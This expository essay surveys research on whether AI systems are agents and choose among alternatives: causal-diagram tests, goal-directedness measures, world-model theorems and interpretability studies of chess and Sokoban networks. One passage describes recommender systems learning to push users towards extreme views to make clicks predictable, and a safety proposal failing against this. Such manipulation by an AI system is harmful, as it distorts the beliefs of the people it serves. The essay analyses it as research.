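The first cart still arrives every time, and the cart with the lookup table now hits the obstacle every time. The seven-variable diagram could not distinguish the two carts, because intervening on the values of its variables never changed a rule.

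The algorithms also identify what the chooser is trying to achieve. Suppose the customer stands beside the obstacle, so the cart can deliver its parcel only by taking the blocked lane. An informed chooser changes its rule again, but would not if its output had no effect on the relay or the lamp. The arrow from Ã to C̃ is therefore terminal, which makes C a decision and A a utility. The arrow from W̃ to C̃ is not terminal, because the chooser would have no reason to care which way the wheels turned if both lanes led safely to the customer.

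If the technician swaps the wires without updating the description, the chooser keeps its old rule and the cart crashes. The crash does not count against the chooser as an agent, because the definition concerns what a system would do if it knew about the change. An experimenter therefore needs a way to inform each part. This is easy with people, who understand language, but a relay cannot be informed of anything, so its failure to adapt results from how it is built rather than from a poor explanation.

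### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

A thermostat turns the heater on when a room gets cold. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so it is not an agent by this definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise describes the thermostat as purely reactive, and says an agent must be able to change its behaviour when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes.

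However, the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because it would stay the same if its actions began to have different effects. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

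The test separates the chooser from the relay only if we leave out the people who built them. The programmer of the cart's lookup table would have written the opposite list for a cart with reversed steering, so the table and its programmer together pass the test. But the relay and the engineer who installed it also pass, because if the chooser's rule had to stay the same, an engineer who knew about the reversed steering would have fitted a relay that inverts the signal. Almost any part that somebody designed for a purpose would pass if we included its designer.

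Nobody rewrites the chooser's code when the wires are swapped, so in one sense the chooser is as frozen as the lookup table. It adapts because its code takes a description of the steering as an input. A trained policy that took a description of its environment as an input might adapt in the same way, without further training.

### Finding two agents in one learner

A common design in reinforcement learning has two components, an actor and a critic. The critic scores each available action by estimating the reward it will bring, and the actor uses these scores to pick an action. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximizing only the critic's score. The critic's utility is −(reward − score)², which is highest when its score matches the actual reward.

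Suppose we change how actions affect the state and hold every other mechanism fixed, including the critic's policy. The actor does not adapt, because it receives the same scores from the critic. If we hold the actor's policy fixed instead, the critic does adapt, because its old estimates are now wrong. The algorithms therefore identify two agents with different goals. In the system as a whole, a change in the world alters the critic's scores, which alter the actor's choices.

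This matters for predicting what the system will try to influence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as its only agent. In that diagram, the path from the critic's decision to its utility bypasses both the state and the reward, which suggests that the system is not trying to influence either. In practice, such a system is built to obtain reward by changing the state. The algorithms rule out Christiano's diagram because it does not mark the actor's choice as a decision. (A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also correct, so the number of agents depends on which variables the diagram includes.)

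The paper uses the same method to criticise a safety proposal for systems that recommend online content. Such a system may learn to push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. The proposal would reward the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. But developers often build such models from records of how earlier users responded to recommendations. If people's opinions began to change in a different way, the records would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the influence is goal-directed. The original diagram did not show this because it had no mechanism variables.

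### Telling a rule from an input

The test depends on first dividing variables into mechanisms and object-level variables. Ryan Carey, who has also worked on causal influence diagrams, objected in the comments on zac_kenton's post that a physical system does not come with this division. Someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

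Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, and pointed to an appendix that derives it for repeated games. In the appendix's example, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward each time. Its policy in the second round depends on what it picked and received in the first. If we leave the first round's values out of the diagram and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, the influence of the rewards on the policy becomes an arrow between mechanisms. So anyone who knows the object-level variables of a repeated game can derive the mechanisms from them.

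Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This answers part of the objection, since repetition does give a natural division, but many decisions happen only once. Everitt also described his thoughts on proper agents as half-developed, and said the work's main value lay in clarifying concepts, whether or not it led to practical algorithms.

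A small change to the lookup table shows why the division matters. Give the table a second input, from a switch that records whether the steering is reversed, and extend the list to four lines:

| Sensor | Steering | Output |
|---|---|---|
| L | normal | R |
| R | normal | L |
| L | reversed | L |
| R | reversed | R |

If the switch is an ordinary input, the table fails the test because it has one policy that never changes. If the switch is a way of giving the table information about a mechanism, the table passes because its rule for responding to the sensor changes with the steering. We can make the test harder by trying a change that is not on the table's list, such as moving the customer to the blocked lane, but a longer list could cover that too. Whether a system needs an internal model to adapt to enough different changes is a separate question.

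### Degrees of goal-directedness

An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) does not use mechanism variables. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour more concisely by giving it an objective. For example, "it is trying to reach the exit" is much shorter than a list of everything the system does. Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a "device", which follows a rule without having a goal.

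Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to using compression as a test for agents. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is little to compress. The chooser has four policies, so two bits are enough to specify any of them, and mentioning a goal cannot make the description much shorter. This objection weakens as behaviour becomes more complicated. The second applies even to complicated behaviour. The test uses only what a system actually does, so it can wrongly classify the rock that blocks the pipe as an agent.

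*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to the idea that a goal is worth attributing when it helps to predict behaviour. It criticises *Discovering Agents*, which Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt also worked on, for giving different verdicts on essentially the same model. The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* find an agent when we draw the mouse with mechanism variables, but not when we turn the same quantities into ordinary variables. The older method also gives only a yes or a no, while the new one measures degrees of goal-directedness.

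The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two ways of predicting a decision. One assumes that the system favours actions with higher expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it picks among its n possible actions at random. For a single decision d made with information s,

MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

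where π_β(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d given s). The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an average log probability of log(1/2) = −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for two options.

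MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility does not change MEG, and that MEG is zero for anything the decision cannot affect. They tested MEG in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its MEG fell towards zero. MEG also fell when they made the goal region larger, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

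MEG does not distinguish the chooser from the lookup table or the relay. When the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, all three always output the lane that leads to arrival, so each has an MEG of 0.69 for arrival. The lamp scores 0. If we reverse the steering, the lookup table sends the cart into the obstacle every time but still scores 0.69 for arrival, because MEG gives consistently avoiding an outcome the same score as consistently achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative in such cases. They also suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions, as the adaptation test does, may separate true goals from spurious ones.

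The choice of variables also matters a great deal for MEG. Any deterministic system has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a simpler measure, based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few situations.

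A weak player may be trying as hard as a strong one, so success at a task is a poor measure of how far someone is pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then used the results to simulate how tall its towers would be if it fully used that ability. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm, the model scores 0.5 because it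 achieved half of the possible improvement over random.

The study tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before building its towers. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. But the score is based on the goal given in the prompt, so a model that had learned in training to keep its answers short would score badly even if it pursued that goal very consistently.

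### Telling a language model about a change

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) adopts the definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it would usually not count as an agent under the 2022 conclusion about trained policies. But like the chooser, it reads descriptions of its situation and can respond to them.

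*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that comes close to an adaptation test, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first, which it did in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model collected it in only 17% of runs.

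So the model mostly fetched the key when doing so would help. But the 17% is not negligible, and 75% of the model's wrong moves in the version without a door were towards the useless key. A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). This looks more like a habit of collecting keys than a response to consequences.

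Carey's objection applies here too. The model's input included a map showing the door, so the model may have followed a single unchanging policy of fetching the key if the map shows a door. A more demanding experiment, similar to reversing the cart's steering, would keep the map the same and tell the model that "left" now moves it right. A model could also learn of such a change without being told. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025), a language model explores an unfamiliar environment, and a second step turns the record of its exploration into a written list of how the environment responds to actions. The model then uses the list to guide its decisions.

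Another way to test for adaptation is to change what success leads to. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven language models pairs of prompts for the same task, such as an essay or a translation. The prompts differed only in the stated result of doing the task well, for example how many lives it would save in a particular country. Judges who had not seen these statements compared the two pieces of work to find out whether a model did better when it preferred the promised result. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. By the adaptation test, an outcome that makes no difference to a model's policy is not one of its utilities. But the model may not have believed that a translation would save lives, and then it would have had no change to adapt to. Wording can affect effort, since Gemini 2.0 Flash built worse towers when Everitt and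 colleagues told it that its answer didn't matter.

Passing an adaptation test would not show where a model's goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective. A language model's training and input determine its response, apart from some randomness, so an objective supplied from outside can explain its behaviour without any objective of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour settles which explanation is correct. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not require a goal to originate in the agent, and it would be hard to satisfy if it did. The chooser got its goal from a programmer, and GPT-OSS-20B looked for the key because a prompt told it to reach a square on the other side of a door.

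## What must a system do internally to count as choosing?

A lookup table with extra entries for reversed steering can pass an adaptation test without comparing the two lanes. If choosing is a process and not just a pattern of outputs, we need to know what the process consists of. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy describes a very simple process with two stages. The first works out the possible actions and what each would lead to, and the second picks the action with the most preferred result and carries it out.

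McCarthy used "free will" to mean only this process. The system doesn't have to know that it has options, and it doesn't have to deserve praise or blame for what it picks. In a 1984 letter, *Free will and determinism*, he suggested that philosophers dwell on what someone "could have" done because they are interested in praise and blame, whereas a robot mostly needs to know what it can do next.

### Two formulas and greedy John

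The theory uses the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a takes place in situation s. For an actor with two possible actions, a₁ and a₂, McCarthy's formulas are, with slightly simplified notation:

(1) Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

(2) Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), otherwise a₂

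In words, the actor does the action it chooses. It chooses a₁ if it prefers the result of a₁ to that of a₂, and otherwise it chooses a₂. If the actor is indifferent, it chooses a₂, so the formulas always give a single action.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he has more money. Action A₁ would leave him with $2 million and A₂ with $1 million. He prefers the result of A₁, so formula 2 gives A₁ as his choice, and by formula 1 he does A₁. McCarthy thought this might be about the simplest system that could have free will. He disagreed with Dennett, who had argued that free will requires complexity.

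The Result function gives one outcome for A₁ and another for A₂, but it does not alone determine which action John will take. McCarthy calls a theory of this kind nondeterministic, although it need not involve chance. Adding formula 2 makes the theory deterministic. The process that picks the action can be fully deterministic, but it must use a theory that leaves the action open, because it cannot compare two results if its theory covers only one of them.

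### Options that the system will not take

McCarthy (2000) points out that a deterministic program that decides by reasoning has not computed its output while it is deciding, so it is appropriate for it to treat its options as open, including those it will never take. Outside observers may have to leave options open too. For example, a chess program's human opponent may be able to rule out the disastrous moves but not tell which of two others the program will play.

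Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains the word "could" through a simple planning program. The program starts from the present state and builds up a collection of states it has found a way to reach. It labels its basic actions "reachable" from the start, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through, and then labels whatever they lead to the same way. For example, if it can throw a rock and a thrown rock would break the window, it can break the window. The label means that a path to the state exists, even if the program never takes it.

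On this account, "I could jump off the cliff" can be true of someone whose brain will certainly not choose to jump. Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could", as in "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to", from the "could" of probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time". He also argues that a deterministic program cannot save effort by going straight to the only output it can give, because it has to finish comparing its options to determine which output that is.

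Drescher makes a similar point with a creature in a simulated world that has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The creature works out what would happen if it moved each way, then moves towards the fruit. It avoids the cliff because it considered moving towards it. Drescher compares this with adding up a list of numbers, where the total is settled in advance but the addition still takes place.

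Many choosers also discard some options before they compare the rest. McCarthy notes that people often leave out actions with obviously bad consequences. A person reminded of such an action may reply that they could do it but "really can't". This may explain why someone says they cannot go without saying goodbye, a use of "cannot" that McCarthy and Hayes could not account for.

### Choice machines and situation-action rules

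A system can also go straight from situation to action, which McCarthy calls following situation-action rules. He reports that Drescher had contrasted such rules with a "prediction-value paradigm", in which a system predicts results and evaluates them. Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) treats free choice as arising from deterministic mechanisms, and McCarthy found its notion of a choice system fairly close to his own. The cart's chooser is a choice machine in this sense, and the two-line table is a situation-action machine.

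Another name for a choice machine is a could/would/should algorithm. It has a list of actions it could take and a score for how well things would go after each, and it takes the action with the highest score. This definition is loose, because any list and any scores will satisfy it. A cart that scored each lane by the number of letters in its name would give left 4 and right 5, and would always go right. It compares scores, but they have nothing to do with consequences. A system can choose badly, so we shouldn't require its predictions to be correct, but they should at least depend on what it has stored or learned about the effects of its actions.

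McCarthy applied his version of the distinction to many cases:

| System | Free will in McCarthy's sense? |
|---|---|
| Chess program that looks ahead | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe program that considers its moves | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe program that looks up each position in a table | no |
| Ken Thompson's table-lookup programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces | no |
| An animal's blink reflex | no |
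| Weighing whether to risk an eye injury by going through some bushes | yes |
| A frog catching a fly | probably not |

McCarthy called his view of the frog a prejudice and described evidence that would change his mind. Suppose part of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly in its mouth, and responds in the same way, perhaps more weakly, when the frog sees that kind of fly. If the frog saw two flies, imagined the taste of each in turn, and then consistently picked one by taste, he would accept that it chooses.

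The criterion also excludes much of what people do. With practice, people often stop comparing consequences and respond automatically. A driver who brakes by reflex therefore isn't choosing to brake, though a learner who thinks about it first is. Some may find this too strict, since we ordinarily hold skilled drivers responsible for how they brake. McCarthy could reply that responsibility is a separate matter.

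He thought some systems that choose have more free will than others. A typical chess program scores its moves one at a time and compares only the scores. Human players compare the consequences in more detail and also think about their set of options as a whole. For instance, they try to put their opponents in "cramped" positions, which offer few moves that are not disastrous.

### The six baffles

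McCarthy proposed an experiment to test whether apes choose. An ape can push a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could work out where each push would send the prize. But it could also learn a rule that links the baffle's position to the winning push, and an onlooker might not be able to tell which the ape was doing.

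Six baffles with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. McCarthy suggested training the ape on 32 of them and testing it on the other 32. An ape that had only memorised the first set would have to guess and get about 16 of the new ones right. If the ape succeeded on the new ones without further trial and error, he thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it could predict the bounces.

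The test rules out memorisation better than it rules out shortcuts. Suppose each baffle either sends the prize to the opposite side or leaves it on the same side. The ape could then win every time by pushing towards itself when the number of reversing baffles is even and away when it is odd, without imagining where the prize would go. A less regular arrangement would make such shortcuts harder to find, but success would still be primarily evidence of generalisation and only indirect evidence that the ape compares consequences.

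### Why should structure matter?

If a table gives the same output as a chooser in every situation, why say that only one of them chooses? McCarthy accepted that the behaviour could be identical but held that free will "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior". His example is a tic-tac-toe table that makes perfect moves without considering any alternatives.

This answer is partly a definition, but the difference it describes is physical. Suppose we add variables to the causal diagram for the chooser's two predictions, V_L and V_R, each of which is 1 for arrival and 0 for failure. With the obstacle on the left, V_L = 0, V_R = 1 and the output is R. If an engineer sets V_L to 1 and V_R to 0, the output changes to L, though the sensor's reading stays the same. The two-line table contains outputs but no predictions, so nothing in it corresponds to the result of the lane not taken.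 A causal diagram can therefore distinguish the two carts if it includes the chooser's internal variables.

Compression cannot be the whole difference between a chooser and a lookup table. Another version of the objection holds that it is, since both compute an output from an input. A chooser often does take up less space. If the best lane depended on 20 yes-or-no facts, a full table would need 1,048,576 lines, while a chooser could store how each fact affects the trip and calculate the best lane only for situations that arise. But the cart's two-line table is shorter than any program that predicts and compares, and many compressed tables, such as the odd-or-even rule for the baffles, never compare alternatives.

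A table's size matters more when we ask which systems we are likely to find in practice. McCarthy thought tables infeasible for chess positions with more than five pieces, and conjectured that any successful program for the full game must compare consequences. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but notes that real machine learning models have limited memory. So in a rich environment, behaviour can be good evidence that a system chooses, though it cannot prove it.

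How the table got its entries also matters. Thompson's tables came from retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games and compares moves along the way. The programs that read the tables don't compare moves, because an earlier program has already done so. Similarly, a printed book of sums gives correct totals without adding, and we would be surprised if nobody had ever calculated them.

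### Does adapting require a model of the world?

If a system needed a model of the world to cope with enough different circumstances, its behaviour would reveal more about its structure than the table objection suggests. Many people quote the good regulator theorem of 1970 to show that it does, but the theorem establishes much less than the version they often give, that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. A controller that gives the same output in every state can satisfy the theorem, so even a chooser stuck on L might qualify.

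*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a stronger result about an agent that makes one decision to get a high utility. Local interventions change the agent's environment. Each alters a variable regardless of the others' values, for example by fixing its value or flipping yes to no. A mixture of interventions applies each with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practise in the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

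Their proof requires two assumptions about the task. The decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, and the best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment. For almost all tasks of this kind:

- The best policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal diagram and the joint probabilities of every variable that affects the utility.
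- Policies with regret of at most δ determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak arrows.
- In the other direction, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

A guessing game shows how a policy can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent has to guess which lane is blocked, without a sensor, and the obstacle is on the left with probability p = 0.8. We tell the agent that someone will move the obstacle to the right with probability q and otherwise leave it where it is. The probability of "left" becomes 0.8(1 − q), so the best guess switches from left to right when

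0.8(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.375.

An observer who doesn't know p can raise q until the guess switches, at q = 0.375, and then calculate p = 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The proof recovers the whole model in the same way, from the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

"Almost all" excludes tasks with finely balanced numbers. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the utility, not its average, the best policy doesn't depend on that variable, so we can't learn about the variable from the policy. The first assumption is a more serious limit here, because the cart's output affects the relay and the wheels, which affect arrival. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cart as drawn, though Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended to such cases. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is far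 more than coping with reversed steering.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens next. The environment has finitely many states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and its policy is deterministic.

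The agent has to achieve sequences of up to n subgoals, and sometimes it may pick between two sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who knows its policy can then calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In this method, we ask the agent to achieve either of two incompatible goals and infer from its action which one it is more likely to achieve. For instance, to measure how often the wheels slip, we could offer it a choice between at most k slips in 100 turns and more than k. If its preference switches at about k = 10, the wheels slip about a tenth of the time.

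| Actual probability P | Longest sequence n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode a fairly accurate model if it can maintain that rate for very long sequences. But in the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent may know nothing about some rare events.

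Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Handling new goals requires less knowledge than handling new environments. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know this if someone may intervene on one of them.

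*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. But if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the probabilities, and then they can't be recovered from the policy.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must reach immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy gives no useful bound on the probabilities. This limit applies to machines like the cart, whose chooser makes a single decision per trip. If we treat the trip as one step, the chooser's behaviour does not show that it has a model, though we know it has one because we specified its parts.

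The theorems don't exclude lookup tables either. In the guessing game, a table with two lines, "left if q is below 0.375" and "right otherwise", would follow the best policy for every q. We could calculate p = 0.8 from the table, but the table would never use that number to compare anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. To find out whether a system that adapts well also weighs alternatives, we have to examine its internal workings, as researchers have begun to do with trained neural networks.

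## Has the weighing of alternatives been found inside trained neural networks?

An engineer can change the chooser's predictions, V_L and V_R, because its designer knows where it stores them. A trained neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations that reach it. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what any activation should stand for. To find out whether a network compares alternatives, researchers must look for activations that correspond to options and predicted results, then show that the output depends on them.

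### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the network, such as a move it will make later. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score w_k · g, where g is a list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, the cart's lamp would let a probe predict the lane perfectly, although the lamp affects nothing.

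To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene while it runs. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), add a chosen pattern to a group of activations (steering), or replace activations with their values from a run on a different input (activation patching). The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the researchers compare its output with the original. All three are interventions of the do(X = x) kind on variables inside the network.

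Researchers who change a network's behavior by intervening on it may have identified only a stored plan. If changing an activation from "right" to "left" makes a network go left, the activation could be like the relay's signal in the cart, which has the same effect when changed. To meet McCarthy's two-stage criterion, a network must select by comparing predicted results. The strongest evidence would therefore come from changing a predicted result, keeping the input fixed, and finding that the selection changes, as it does when V_L and V_R are swapped in the cart.

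### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search explores many lines of play and picks the move it has visited most, so the engine as a whole compares alternatives by design. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network takes a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the activations for one square.

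They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that affected the stronger network's output a lot and the weaker one's only a little, since such changes were more likely to matter through look-ahead than through simple rules of thumb. Then they ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

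In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. When the researchers replaced the layer-10 activations of the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. Log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), so a move with a probability of 50% would drop to

1/(1 + e^1.88) = 0.13, or 13%.

For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the one they had altered and the one where the first move lands. These effects averaged only 0.55. So the network's first move depended heavily on what it had stored about the square where a later move would land.

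Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. The network passes information between squares through components called attention heads. In one head, they set to zero the single number that governs the link from the later move's square to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log odds then fell by more than 1.5, and cutting this one link had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

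These results concern look-ahead along one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. As expected, corrupting the square of B's first move made the network favour A. Corrupting the square of B's later move often had the same effect, and both results held with A and B reversed. The network therefore represented both lines, and the information it had stored about the later part of one affected which line it favoured.

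The probabilities of the moves have to add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. The network might score each line separately and compare only the scores. That would be enough for McCarthy, who counted ordinary chess programs, which work this way, as choosing. It is still uncertain whether the scores come from predicted results. Cruz found that the head described above responds to certain patterns of squares, such as a sacrifice that the opponent captures, at several depths in a line. The head also matters much more in some kinds of puzzle than in others. This could be a general method of looking ahead or a very good sense of which patterns win, and Cruz says the experiments cannot settle which.

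### Right moves that the network does not play

Look-ahead can also work correctly without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have played had it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. They repeated the 2024 experiments on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last stage of the final layer.

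Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers had learned a general preference for safety. They tested this by steering layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

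The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a position. The researchers ran it on the positions that follow the right move and the move the network preferred. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher. A two-stage program that chose between the two moves by comparing these estimates would have avoided nearly all of the mistakes, so the network's move in these puzzles does not come from such a comparison.

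The network's caution here does not reflect what training rewarded, so it differs from that of a player who sees a winning sacrifice and chooses to decline it. The network learned by imitating the results of the search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the right move. They suggest that a habit that works in most games carries over to positions where it fails. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in every one of these puzzles.

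### Two paths for one box

The strongest evidence that a network selects among options comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The network carries activations from one move to the next and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

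Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the network followed these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for the answer "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

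| Layer changed | Player's route, learned patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

There were 200 levels of each type. The random patterns were about as large as the learned ones, so size alone does not explain the difference. Still, random patterns diverted the network in roughly 30% of attempts in five of the six comparisons, and their success varied widely between patterns.

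These results show that the network acts on a plan. Bush and colleagues also required a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and their evidence for this is mostly examples. In one, the network starts to form a direct route, which turns out to be blocked, and replaces it with a longer one. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five moves before it started, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

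Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of this process by examining the connections in a very similar network. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent movement in one direction and have one value per square. A high value in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

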